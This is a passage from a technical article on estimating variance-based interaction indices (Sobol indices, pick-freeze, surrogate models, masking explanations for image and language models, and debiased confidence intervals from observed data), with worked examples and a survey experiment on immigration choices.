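| 25–29, 1994 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 41% |
| 25–29, 2018 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 55% |
| 40–44, 1994 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 33% |
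| 40–44, 2018 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 15.7 | 1.1 | 20% |
| Over 60, 1994 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 | 31% |
| Over 60, 2018 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 0.6 | 12% |

These figures come from Venn diagrams, which do not make clear whether the numbers for race, sex and education include the overlaps. The 1994 figures match the total explainabilities that Gao and Zhao list separately, so the numbers do include them. The 2.9% for sex among people aged 25 to 29 already contains the 1.2% for its interaction with education.

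Gao and Zhao write that the interaction makes up about a third to a half of sex's total explainability. This roughly fits the three groups from 1994, but in 2018 the proportion ranges from 12% to 55%. If the figures for sex are read as excluding the interaction, the 2018 range becomes 10% to 35%, which still doesn't fit the statement.

Education explains more of the variance in log income than sex does in every group in the table, and race explains very little. Sex explains less in 2018 than in 1994 at all three ages, which Gao and Zhao interpret as a sign that income inequality between men and women is narrowing. Most of the variance remains unexplained. If sex and education are the only features that interact, the three features together explain between 8% and 21% of it.

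The theory provides a check on the estimates. Sex has no causes in the graph, so its total should be the same whether or not the analysis includes race and education. For people over 60 in 1994, the estimates were 9.5% with both, 10.2% with race only and 11% with neither. The difference of 1.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest must come from estimation error, and it is larger than the sex-by-education interaction in four of the six groups.

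The choice of estimator made a much larger difference. Gao and Zhao also tried a model that adds noise with the same distribution for everyone, which gave totals for education as low as a fifth of the main results. Another model, with normally distributed noise whose variance could differ between people, gave totals for sex up to three times as high as the main results. They prefer the quantile method because education and log income have skewed distributions whose shapes differ between groups. This is a sensible reason, but the size of the interactions remains very uncertain.

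Gao and Zhao also calculated Shapley values for sex from the total explainabilities. If sex is the only feature, its Shapley value equals its total. Adding education lowers that value by half of the interaction between sex and education, or 1.5 percentage points for people over 60 in 1994. The Shapley values therefore varied much more with the choice of features than the totals did.

Without comonotonicity, the bounds on the total are wide. For people over 60 in 1994, they are about 10% to 98% for sex, 12% to 88% for education and 0.4% to 89% for race. The upper bounds are generally higher than necessary, so the true ranges may be narrower. The graph also assumes that education and income have no unmeasured common cause. Family wealth could easily be one, in which case even the lower bounds may be wrong.

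## Estimation when the model can be queried freely

Anyone who can run a model on any input can redraw feature values and see how the predictions change. The accuracy of the estimates then depends mainly on the number of runs. A run takes almost no time for a small regression model but can take hours for an engineering simulation.

### The pick-freeze method

The standard method, pick-freeze, redraws some features and freezes the rest. For independent features it has four steps:

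1. Draw N cases at random and store them in a table A, with one row per case and one column per feature. Draw a second table B independently in the same way.
2. To redraw a set of features S, copy A and replace the columns of S with those from B. Call the copy A_S.
3. Run the model on every row of A and A_S.
4. Compare the two predictions in each row.

Jansen's formula for the total index uses squared differences:

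T_S = average of (f(A) − f(A_S))² / (2·Var(f)).

Sobol′'s formula for the closed index uses products. The two predictions in a row share every feature outside S, and their covariance is the variance that those shared features explain. The closed index of the features outside S is therefore

[average of f(A)·f(A_S) − (average prediction)²] / Var(f).

In the running example, replacing X2 and X3 gives a covariance of 4, so the closed index of X1 is 0.4. Owen notes that this formula gives slightly low estimates because it squares an estimated average, and provides a correction that needs no extra model runs.

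The total interaction index of X1 and X2 takes four predictions per draw. With A₁, A₂ and A₁₂ for the copies in which X1, X2 or both come from B, the double difference is Δ = f(A₁₂) − f(A₁) − f(A₂) + f(A), and the estimate is

I₁₂ = average of Δ² / (4·Var(f)).

Here are four draws from the running example, f = 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3:

| X1, X2, X3 in A | X1, X2 in B | f(A) | f(A₁) | f(A₂) | f(A₁₂) | Δ | Δ²/4 |
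|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1 | +1, −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 10, twice the true value of 5, because both features happened to change in half of these draws. In the long run, they both change in a quarter of draws.

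### Squaring double differences or subtracting total indices

The inclusion-exclusion rule, I₁₂ = T₁ + T₂ − T₁₂, requires fewer model runs. A₁ and A₂ differ only in columns X1 and X2, so comparing their predictions gives T₁₂ without running the model on A₁₂. Owen credits Andrea Saltelli with showing in 2002 that d + 2 runs per draw are enough to estimate all first-order indices and the total indices of all features and all pairs.

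With these runs, the subtraction in each draw simplifies to the product

(f(A) − f(A₁))·(f(A) − f(A₂)).

In the first two draws above, the product is 10·8 = 80 and 2·(−4) = −8. Because the product can be negative, the estimated index can be too. The product also varies between draws when the features do not interact. For the additive function 2·X1 + X2, it is +8 or −8 whenever both features change, and these values cancel only over many draws, whereas the double difference is zero in every draw.

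The table shows the standard error of each estimate, the typical size of its random error, for 1,000 draws and a known variance of f.

| Function and pair | True index | Standard error, double differences | Standard error, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, X1 and X2 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| Running example, X1 and X3 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 2·X1 + X2, X1 and X2 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

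For the weak interaction between X1 and X3, subtraction needs almost 12 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Owen found even larger gaps for four-way interactions in a function of eight features. He compared the squared version, which needs 16 runs per draw, with a product version that needs 7. After allowing for the extra runs, squaring was 14.7 times as efficient for a set with an index of 3.3%, and 2,710 times as efficient for one with an index of 0.015%.

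The drawback of double differences is the number of runs. To cover all pairs, each draw needs one run for the original case, one for each feature and one for each pair:

1 + d + d(d − 1)/2.

Double differences need 56 runs for 10 features and 5,051 for 100, while subtraction needs 12 and 102. Suppose we add seven irrelevant features to the running example, for a total of ten, and give both methods the same number of runs. Double differences are then about 2.5 times as efficient for X1 and X3, but subtraction is about 2.5 times as efficient for X1 and X2. With 100 features, subtraction is more efficient for both pairs. I would therefore use subtraction for a first look at a model with many features, and double differences for the pairs that matter or that may not interact at all.

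### Second-order indices and small effects

Squaring cannot rule out negative estimates for second-order indices. Owen proved that any average of squared combinations of predictions includes the variance component of all d features together. The closed index of a smaller set excludes that component, and so does the second-order index when there are more than two features, so any unbiased estimate of these indices can come out negative. Estimating the closed indices of all pairs takes only 2d + 2 model runs per draw, or 22 for 10 features.

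Sobol′'s formula is least reliable for small indices, because the product f(A)·f(A_S) varies widely from draw to draw even when the covariance of its two factors is close to zero. One remedy, when estimating the closed index of a set, is to multiply f(A) by the difference between the prediction for an unrelated case B with the set's columns taken from A and the prediction for B itself. If the set has little effect on the model's output, these two predictions are nearly equal and most of the noise cancels.

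This takes three runs per draw instead of two, so it is worth using only for small indices. In Owen's test with 10,000 draws, it was about half as efficient as Sobol′'s formula for an index of 0.50, equally efficient for 0.09 and 2.5 times as efficient for 0.02. For the smallest index, Sobol′'s formula gave a negative estimate in 3.4% of trials, compared with 0.01% for the three-run method.

*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) estimates all the Sobol indices jointly by treating them as the solution of a single constrained optimization problem.

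### Nested simulation

Nested simulation is a more obvious way to estimate a closed index, because it follows the index's definition. We draw K values of X1. At each value, we run the model N times with the other features drawn at random and average the N predictions. We then take the variance of the K averages.

The averages still contain some noise from the other features, which inflates their variance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the bias as (Var(f) − V)/N, where V is the true variance explained by X1. In the running example, X3 explains nothing alone, but with N = 10 its estimated share of the variance would average 10%.

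Reducing this bias requires more runs at each value, which leaves fewer values for the same budget. As a result, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many runs, compared with 100 times for pick-freeze. Zhang and Chen examine three corrections:

- **Subtracting the noise.** The spread of predictions at each value of X1 shows how much noise the averages contain. Subtracting this noise removes the bias and restores the faster rate, but choosing N well requires a pilot experiment.
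- **The jackknife.** One recalculates the estimate with a section of the runs left out, repeats this for every section, and combines the results so that the bias cancels. The slower rate remains, because the same runs supply both the averages and the overall mean.
- **The split jackknife.** A separate sample supplies the overall mean. This restores the faster rate without a pilot experiment.

In Zhang and Chen's tests, which included a rainfall model with five parameters, ordinary pick-freeze was best for indices above about 0.4, and a version by Owen that multiplies two differences was best for indices below 0.1. They recommend the split jackknife when the size of the index is unknown.

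The advice changes with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each feature's range into equally likely intervals and draws once from each. This makes the cases depend on one another, so the corrections no longer cancel the bias. With a fixed N, the error of the split jackknife stops shrinking however large the budget, but uncorrected nested simulation improves and becomes the most reliable choice overall. Its faster convergence applies only to single features, but a second-order index also needs the closed index of a pair.

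### Surrogate models

If each model run takes a lot of computation, analysts can fit a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the model, and calculate the indices from its formula. One such surrogate is the polynomial chaos expansion mentioned earlier. If each of its polynomials has a variance of 1, the variance component of a set of features is the sum of the squared weights of all polynomials that contain exactly those features. In the running example, the weights are 2, 1, 2 and 1. The total interaction index of X1 and X2 is the sum of the squared weights of every term containing both features, divided by the total variance, which gives (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis* (2025) notes that this step adds no computational burden once the surrogate exists.

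The difficulty with polynomial chaos surrogates is that the number of polynomials grows quickly with the number of features. Up to degree three, there are 286 polynomials for 10 features and 176,851 for 100. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) uses these surrogates for ensembles of generative models and shows that the ensemble size needed for accurate indices grows in proportion to the number of polynomials.

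Low-rank surrogates grow more slowly because they are sums of a few products, with one factor per feature. The running example is the sum of the three products 2·X1, X2 and X1·X2·(2 + X3). Averaging over a feature replaces its factor with the factor's mean, so the conditional expectations are easy to calculate. Ballester-Ripoll and colleagues use tensor trains, which replace the factors with small matrices and multiply them in a chain.

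All these indices describe the surrogate, which may miss an interaction in the original model. A polynomial of degree two fitted to the running example would leave out X1·X2·X3. It would seem to fit well, explaining 90% of the variance, but the index for X1 and X3 would be 0 instead of 0.1, and the index for X1 and X2 would be 0.44 instead of 0.5. Noise in the fitted weights causes the opposite error, because squaring turns even random weights into positive variance components. Testing the surrogate on new runs shows how much variance it misses, but not which features account for that variance.

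*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) introduces MJBoost, a model that allows interactions of any order and is still easy to decompose. It sums many units of the form g(φ₁(X1) + φ₂(X2) + …), where g and each φ are smooth curves. Given X1, a unit's average depends only on the distribution of the sum of the other φ terms. A computer can find that distribution one feature at a time, without random sampling.

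On synthetic functions with interactions of three to six features, MJBoost recovered the share of variance at each order to within 0.04. On 35 real regression tasks, main effects and pairwise terms explained a median of 99.2% of the variance of the fitted models. MJBoost was more accurate than the explainable boosting machine, a popular model limited to main effects and pairs, on 21 of those tasks and less accurate on two. Cheon and colleagues fitted MJBoost to data, but it could also be fitted to the predictions of a black box.

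### Tree ensembles

Many black-box models used in practice are ensembles of decision trees, whose structure allows exact calculations. Each leaf of a tree covers a box in the space of features. If the features are independent, the probability of landing in the box is a product with one factor per feature, so every conditional expectation has a simple formula. For example, suppose a tree returns 4 if X1 and X2 are both +1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average prediction is 1 overall, 2 when X1 = +1 and 0 when X1 = −1. The tree therefore equals 1 + X1 + X2 + X1·X2, and the interaction term X1·X2 accounts for a third of its variance.

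*Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees* (2020) derives Sobol indices for whole ensembles in this way. A tree's depth also limits the order of its interactions, so a tree with at most two splits on the path to each prediction cannot contain a three-way interaction.

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the generalised decomposition described in the previous section when features are correlated and their distribution is unknown. TreeHFD divides the feature space into a grid at the thresholds where a tree splits each feature. It treats the terms as constant within each cell and finds them by least squares. The computing time grows linearly with the number of cases. When the density of the data varies within cells, terms that should be uncorrelated are only approximately so.

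*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* compares TreeHFD with the exact formula for categorical features on an ensemble of 100 trees trained on 10,000 synthetic cases. The two methods gave very similar importance scores, but the test was easy because it used only main effects and pairwise interactions. Bénard also finds that TreeSHAP, the usual way of calculating SHAP values for trees, gives noisier terms and can mix main effects with interactions.

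### Screening when there are many features

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so it helps to rule out most of them early. The total interaction index makes this safe, because if a pair's index is zero, every larger set that contains the pair can be ruled out too. If the index is 1%, dropping the pair and all those sets loses at most 1% of the variance, although the losses from many dropped pairs can add up.

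Similarly, the index of a pair cannot exceed the gap between the total and first-order indices of either feature. In the running example this gap is 0.1 for X3, so no pair that includes X3 can have an index above 0.1. A few runs per feature can therefore rule out many pairs before any are examined individually.

When only a few features matter, random groups can save even more runs. In *Randomized pick-freeze for sparse Sobol indices estimation in high dimension*, de Castro and Janon (2018) studied a function of 300 inputs, only three of which had any effect. They estimated the closed indices of 30 random groups, then used the LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to identify the inputs responsible. They found the right three with 180,000 runs instead of 903,000. But the method assumes that a group's closed index is the sum of its members' first-order indices, which holds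 only for additive functions. In the running example, X1 and X2 have a closed index of 0.9, but their first-order indices, 0.4 and 0.1, sum to only 0.5.

*Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure to screen for higher-order interactions. Its score for a set of features measures how much the set's joint effect varies with the other features. For one feature, the joint effect is the slope of the prediction. For a pair, it is the double difference for a small change in both, divided by the sizes of the changes. If the joint effect never varies with the other features, no larger set containing all of these features interacts. The score therefore excludes the set's own component, which the total interaction index includes.

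The procedure has four steps:

1. Drop every feature whose total effect on the prediction is below a threshold.
2. Calculate the score for each remaining feature, and keep those above a second threshold.
3. Consider a pair only if both its features passed, a triple only if all three of its pairs passed, and so on.
4. Train small neural networks, one for each surviving set, whose sum imitates the black box.

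In the running example, when inputs change from −1 to +1 instead of by a small amount, the slope of X1 is 2 + 2·X2 + X2·X3, which has a variance of 5. The scores of X2 and X3 are 5 and 1. The joint effects of the three pairs are 2 + X3, X2 and X1, each with a variance of 1, so the triple is correctly kept.

Choi and colleagues tested Meta-ANOVA on ten synthetic functions, measuring the probability that it ranks a pair that interacts above a pair that doesn't. It averaged 0.922, compared with 0.957 and 0.951 for two methods that inspect a neural network's internals, and 0.870 and 0.764 for two tree-based methods. Its scores ranged from 1.000 on five functions to about 0.75 on two others, so a real interaction can easily fall below the threshold.

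The imitations were close to the originals on five real datasets. For California house prices, the mean squared error rose only from 0.164 to 0.165. This shows that the surviving terms can reproduce the predictions, but not that each of them is real.

Errors in the black box affect scores more for larger sets, because each extra feature requires another difference between predictions. A tree ensemble's prediction is flat between its split points, so the step must be wide enough to cross some of them.

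### Hiding parts of an image

There is no natural way to redraw a single pixel in an image or word in a text, but the analyst can hide parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes. Each part is then a feature, and the features are independent by design because the analyst chooses at random which parts to hide. The variance then describes how the prediction for a single input changes across many masks, rather than how predictions vary across a dataset.

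In 2021, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* applied this idea to image classifiers. The researchers divided each image into an 11-by-11 grid and dimmed each of the 121 regions by a random amount. They used Jansen's formula with 32 draws, spread more evenly than random ones, so each image required 32·(121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the model.

One test checked whether the region with the highest total index lay on the object the classifier had to recognise. On photographs from the COCO dataset, this happened 57.3% of the time for one network, compared with 54.7% for RISE, a rival black-box method that used 8,000 runs. Another test removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the classifier's average score as pixels disappeared, where lower is better. The Sobol method scored 0.121 and RISE 0.127, so its gains on both tests were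 small, but it used half as many runs.

Comparing first-order and total indices also revealed interactions. In a picture of a cat, the tufts on the ears mattered only if an eye was visible. But the method did not identify interacting pairs across the image. That would take far more model runs, since the 121 regions form 7,260 pairs, and 32 draws of double differences for all of them would require 236,224 runs.

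The method did less well on text. When the language model BERT classified film reviews, removing one word at a time explained its predictions better. The random masks removed about half the words, often including the ones that decided the classification. When the researchers removed far fewer words, the results became comparable to those from removing one word at a time. Choosing how much to hide therefore means choosing a reference distribution, and this can change which words seem important.

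### Fourier coefficients and language models

If each part is either visible or hidden with probability one half, we can code the features as +1 and −1. The ANOVA terms are then products of features multiplied by constants, and these constants are called Fourier coefficients. To find the coefficient of a set, we multiply each prediction by the product of the set's features and average over all masks. For X1 and X2 in the running example, this gives

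(0 + 2 + 4 + 6 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 4)/8 = 2.

Its square, 4, is the variance component of the pair. The squares of all the coefficients together give the whole decomposition.

A text with 100 words has 2^100 possible masks, so nobody can calculate the coefficients by running the model on every mask. Researchers rely on sparsity, the finding that a few coefficients account for most of the variance. The SPEX algorithm uses sparsity to search for interactions without listing them all, but it still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100.

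Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. In language models, a strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong effects for smaller sets of the same words. When they removed one feature at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients in two tasks, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients. Boosted trees learn this kind of pattern well because they add one feature at a time.

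ProxySPEX hides random parts of a text, records the model's output for each mask, and trains boosted trees to predict that output. It then calculates the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

The tests covered film reviews of 256 to 512 words, two question-answering tasks and image captions. Butler and colleagues measured an explanation's accuracy as the share of variance in the model's output across new masks that it reproduces. On average, ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than a LASSO with one coefficient per part and no interactions. For a 256-word review, the largest budget was 16,384 runs, about half the number of word pairs. The language models were fairly small, with at most eight billion parameters.

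The Fourier terms are uncorrelated, so if an explanation with exact coefficients reproduces 90% of the variance, the interactions it omits account for the other 10% in total. If the coefficients are estimated, the omitted interactions account for at most 10%.

The main risk is missing an interaction that appears without lower-order effects. If the output were X1·X2·X3, hiding one or two of these features would not change the average output, so splitting on any of them first would not improve the trees' fit. Failing to find an interaction this way is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a double difference of zero.

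Butler and colleagues also applied masking inside a model by switching off attention heads in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Attention heads are the components of a language model that pass information between words. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Because ProxySPEX accounts for interactions, it could remove more heads than the LASSO while preserving performance on a question-answering test.

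## Estimation and confidence intervals from observed data

A researcher with survey answers or patient records cannot choose the feature values. Each case has one setting of the features and one noisy outcome. Applying the methods of the previous section to a model fitted to these data would measure the interactions in that model, including spurious ones. To measure the interaction in the outcome itself, the researcher must both fit a model and correct for its errors.

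### The interaction as four averages

Zhang and Gao express the total interaction index entirely in terms of quantities that data can reveal. Let m be the average outcome given all the features. Let m₋₁ be the average outcome given all features except X1, m₋₂ the average given all except X2, and m₋₁₂ the average given all except these two. Then

I₁₂ = (E[m²] − E[m₋₁²] − E[m₋₂²] + E[m₋₁₂²]) / Var(Y).

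This follows from applying the inclusion-exclusion rule to their formula for total explainability. If there are covariates, all four averages also condition on Z.

Suppose the outcome is the running example plus independent noise with a variance of 10, so that Var(Y) is 20.

| Known features | Average outcome | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3 | 10 |
| X2, X3 | X2 | 1 |
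| X1, X3 | 2·X1 | 4 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 |

The index is (10 − 1 − 4 + 0)/20 = 0.25, down from 0.5 without noise. The interaction contributes the same variance as before, but the total variance is larger, so indices for noisy outcomes tend to be small.

As with total explainability, the features must be independent of each other and of everything else that affects the outcome, and a case's noise must stay the same when its features change. Researchers can partly check the noise assumption by comparing the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, across feature values. The assumption is false if the spread of the residuals varies, but it may still be false if the spread is constant, because no dataset contains the same case under two settings.

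### Why plugging in a fitted model is biased

The plug-in estimate replaces each of the four averages with a fitted regression, squares its predictions and takes their mean. But errors in the regressions carry over directly into the index.

Take m₋₂, which is 2·X1 in the example and has a mean square of 4. Machine-learning methods usually shrink effects towards zero to avoid fitting noise, so the fitted version might be 1.8·X1. Its mean square is 3.24, which is 19% too low. In general, for a fitted regression m̂,

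E[m̂²] = E[m²] + 2·E[m·(m̂ − m)] + E[(m̂ − m)²].

The middle term is proportional to the regression's error. For flexible methods, that error typically shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows, while the random error of an average shrinks at 1/√n. With enough data, the resulting bias can therefore exceed the width of the confidence interval, in which case the interval will miss the true value.

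The remedy is to average 2·Y·m̂ − m̂² instead of m̂². Since the outcome Y is on average equal to m, the expected value of this expression is

2·E[m·m̂] − E[m̂²] = E[m²] − E[(m̂ − m)²].

The correction removes the middle term and leaves only the squared error. In the example, the corrected value is 2·2·1.8 − 3.24 = 3.96, which is 1% too low instead of 19%.

### The one-step correction and cross-fitting

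An influence function makes this kind of correction systematic. It gives each case's first-order effect on an estimate, and its average is zero under the true distribution. For any one of the four mean squares divided by Var(Y), the simpler of Zhang and Gao's two influence functions is

φ = (2·Y·m − m²)/Var(Y) − E[m²]·(Y − E[Y])²/Var(Y)².

The first part is the correction just described. The second part accounts for the variance in the denominator. A case with an extreme outcome raises this variance and so lowers every share. The influence function of the interaction combines four such functions, with the same signs as in the formula for I₁₂.

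The one-step estimate is the plug-in estimate plus the average of φ, with fitted values in place of the unknown ones. Zhang and Gao calculate it by cross-fitting:

1. Divide the cases at random into a few groups of similar size.
2. For each group, use only the other groups to fit a regression of the outcome on all features and to estimate the distribution of each feature. Averaging the regression over the distribution of X1 gives m₋₁, and the same method gives m₋₂ and m₋₁₂.
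3. For each case in the group that was left out, add its value of φ to the plug-in estimate.
4. Average the results over all cases. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error.

Cross-fitting matters because flexible models partly memorize their training data. In the extreme, m̂ would equal Y for every training case, and 2·Y·m̂ − m̂² would equal Y². The features would then appear to explain all the variance, including the noise.

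Zhang and Gao prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if outcomes are bounded and the errors in the estimated regressions and feature distributions shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that sixteen times as much data more than halves them. The remaining bias depends on the squares and products of these errors, so it shrinks faster than 1/√n. The usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is then valid, unless φ is zero for every case.

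### Using the independence of the features

The simple influence function ignores the fact that the features are independent. To see what this costs, let Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where all three parts are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. There is no interaction, and the influence function for I₁₂ reduces to

φ = −2·X1·X2/3.

The error of the estimate is therefore about −2/3 times the average of X1·X2 in the sample. Although the features are independent, this average is rarely exactly zero. With 1,000 cases it is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, which shifts the estimated index by 0.02. This is a small version of the false interaction that correlated features produce in an additive model.

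If the features are known to be independent, this chance correlation carries no information about the interaction. Zhang and Gao's second influence function, the efficient one, removes every part of φ that reflects only such chance dependence. In large samples, its variance is never greater than that of the simple version.

The drawback is that the efficient version requires more estimates, including the average of Y² for each combination of feature values and the average product of two regressions for each value of each feature. Zhang and Gao compared the versions on simulated data with three independent normal features and the outcome

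Y = X1³ + X2³ + X3³ + X1·X2² + σ·X1²·X3 + noise,

where σ sets the strength of one interaction. When they supplied the true regressions, both versions' 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and the efficient version varied less.

The results for interactions were much worse when the regressions had to be estimated. The 95% intervals contained the true interaction in only 83% of 100 trials with the simple version and 79% with the efficient one. The average errors were 0.07 and −0.11, respectively. With so few trials, the difference between 83% and 79% could be chance, but both are too far below 95% to be explained by chance.

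Zhang and Gao recommend the simple version unless the analyst is confident in the additional estimates. Even the simple version's intervals missed the true interaction about one time in six, so an interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence of an interaction.

### Features with no effect

If X1 has no effect on anyone's outcome, m and m₋₁ are identical, and the influence function for the total explainability of X1 is zero for every case. The normal approximation describes only the first-order error, which is then zero. The small higher-order errors of the regressions remain. They need not be normal, and a standard error based on φ does not measure them properly.

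Other researchers have dealt with this by splitting the sample or adding artificial noise, both of which make real effects harder to detect. Zhang and Gao instead use the fact that total explainability is zero only if changing X1 would leave every case's outcome the same. This allows a permutation test:

1. Estimate the total explainability of X1.
2. Shuffle the values of X1 among the cases, leave the outcomes and other features in place, and estimate it again in the same way.
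3. Repeat the shuffle B times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of shuffled estimates at least as large as the original, divided by B + 1.

If X1 has no effect and is independent of the other features, the original dataset has the same distribution as the shuffled ones. The probability of a p-value of 5% or less is then at most 5%, regardless of the sample size or how poorly the regression fits.

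The full procedure has two stages. If the test does not reject zero at the 5% level, the researcher reports zero. Otherwise, the researcher reports the usual 95% interval. Neither stage needs a stricter level. If the true value is zero, the reported result can miss it only when the test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the true value is positive, the test almost always rejects in a large enough sample, and the procedure then has the same coverage as the usual interval.

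In a small sample, the test may fail to reject only because there are too few cases, so reporting exactly zero would be overconfident. Zhang and Gao's alternative is to report every value from zero upwards. This is uninformative, but it does not depend on the test detecting every real effect.

### When only the interaction is zero

The permutation test cannot show whether two features interact. Shuffling X1 destroys its main effect as well as its interactions, so the test can reject its null hypothesis when the features have only additive effects.

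The simple influence function usually doesn't vanish when the interaction is zero. If a and b are the main effects of X1 and X2 in an additive outcome, it equals −2·a·b/Var(Y), which varies across observations as long as both features have an effect. The normal interval is therefore valid in large samples. It fails if either feature has no effect, so it makes sense to test the total explainability of both features first. If one total is zero, all interactions involving that feature are zero.

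The efficient influence function, by contrast, is zero whenever the interaction is zero, so removing the effect of chance correlations leaves no first-order error from which to compute a standard error. This is another reason to use the simple version for interactions.

### An experiment on immigration

Zhang and Gao applied the simple version to a survey experiment by Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto. The 1,396 respondents acted as US immigration officials. Each saw five pairs of fictional immigrants and chose one from each pair to admit, giving 13,960 profiles.

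The experimenters chose the immigrants' attributes at random, with two restrictions. Only immigrants from certain countries could be described as fleeing persecution, and jobs such as doctor required at least two years of college. Zhang and Gao merged each dependent pair into a single feature. They also based the standard errors on differences between respondents rather than profiles, because one person's choices are related to each other.

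| Attribute | Total explainability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans | 0.088 | 0.075 to 0.102 |
| Education and profession | 0.058 | 0.047 to 0.069 |
| Prior trips to the US | 0.037 | 0.028 to 0.046 |
| Language | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.040 |
| Job experience | 0.016 | 0.011 to 0.022 |
| Origin and reason for applying | 0.016 | 0.010 to 0.021 |
| Gender | 0.001 | −0.000 to 0.003 |

Every attribute except gender had a clear effect. The permutation test for gender gave a p-value of 1, meaning every shuffled dataset produced an estimate at least as large as the original, so the two-stage procedure gives an estimate of zero.

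These shares look small partly because the outcome is a single yes/no choice. Respondents admitted exactly half of the profiles, so the variance of the outcome is 0.25. A share of 0.088 corresponds to a variance of 0.022, or a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the probability of admission, which is a substantial effect. Much of the noise presumably comes from the other immigrant in each pair, whose attributes this analysis leaves out.

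The interactions were far smaller:

| Pair of attributes | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans and job experience | 0.0014 | −0.0006 to 0.0034 |
| Job plans and language | 0.0010 | −0.0017 to 0.0038 |
| Job plans and prior trips | −0.0002 | −0.0032 to 0.0029 |

All three intervals include zero and suggest that any interaction is weak. The highest upper limit, 0.0038, corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points. The true limits may be somewhat higher, given how often the intervals were too narrow in the simulations.

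Zhang and Gao also ran a conditional randomization test, which checks whether an interaction exists without measuring its size, and found evidence of one between job plans and job experience. The p-value was 0.0099, or 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 random draws. Multiplied by five, the number of pairs they tested, it is still just under 0.05. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because an interaction can exist and still explain less than half a percent of the variance.

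The assumption that the noise has the same distribution whatever the attributes cannot hold exactly here. The outcome is either 0 or 1, and the noise is the difference between the outcome and the probability of admission, so its distribution changes with that probability. The results are best read as describing how attributes combine to affect the average probability of admission, rather than how they would change each respondent's choice.

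### Comparing similar cases

Some methods avoid fitting a regression. Pick-freeze compares two model runs that share the value of X1, and observed data often contain pairs of cases that nearly do. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sort the cases by X1 and multiply each outcome by the next one in the order, pairing the last case with the first. Their estimate of the first-order index is

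S₁ = [average of Y·Y_next − (average of Y)²] / Var(Y).

Two cases with almost the same X1 have almost the same expected outcome E[Y | X1], while their other features and noise are independent between the two cases. The product of their outcomes therefore averages roughly the square of E[Y | X1]. In the running example, the average outcome is 2 when X1 = +1 and −2 when X1 = −1, so the product averages 4 either way, which is the variance component of X1.

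Sorting the same dataset by each feature in turn gives estimates of all the first-order indices. Gamboa and colleagues prove that the error is approximately normal and shrinks at the rate 1/√n if the outcome is bounded and changes smoothly with X1. In a test with six inputs and 700 model runs, sorting had a mean squared error of 0.0010 for the first input, compared with 0.0096 for pick-freeze. For the other five inputs, its error was about a sixth of that of pick-freeze, which had to divide the 700 runs into seven samples of 100.

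First-order indices alone cannot identify interactions in noisy data, because the variance that main effects leave unexplained also includes noise. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, extend the idea to several features. They multiply each outcome by the outcomes of the K cases (K might be 10) with the most similar values of X1 and X2 together. This gives the closed index of the pair, and subtracting the two first-order indices leaves the second-order index.

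The nearest-neighbour method is fast and needs no model, but close neighbours are hard to find when there are many features. With n cases, the upper bound on its error shrinks at nearly 1/√n for one or two features and at about n^(−1/k) for k features when k is three or more. Halving the bound takes roughly 4 times as many cases for a pair of features, 8 times as many for three and 1,024 times as many for ten. The method is acceptable for the second-order index, which never needs more than two features at once. It is a poor way to estimate the total interaction index when there are many features, because that index requires the average outcome given all of them.

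Chatterjee and colleagues assume continuous features, so their results do not cover yes/no features like those in the running example. They also prove a normal limit only when the features explain none of the variance. This limit can be used to test whether X1 and X2 affect the average outcome at all, but it does not give a confidence interval for their interaction.

Their experiments cover testing and the selection of relevant features, not the accuracy of the second-order index. One result is still relevant to interactions. They simulated 300 cases with ten features, of which only three mattered, and the outcome

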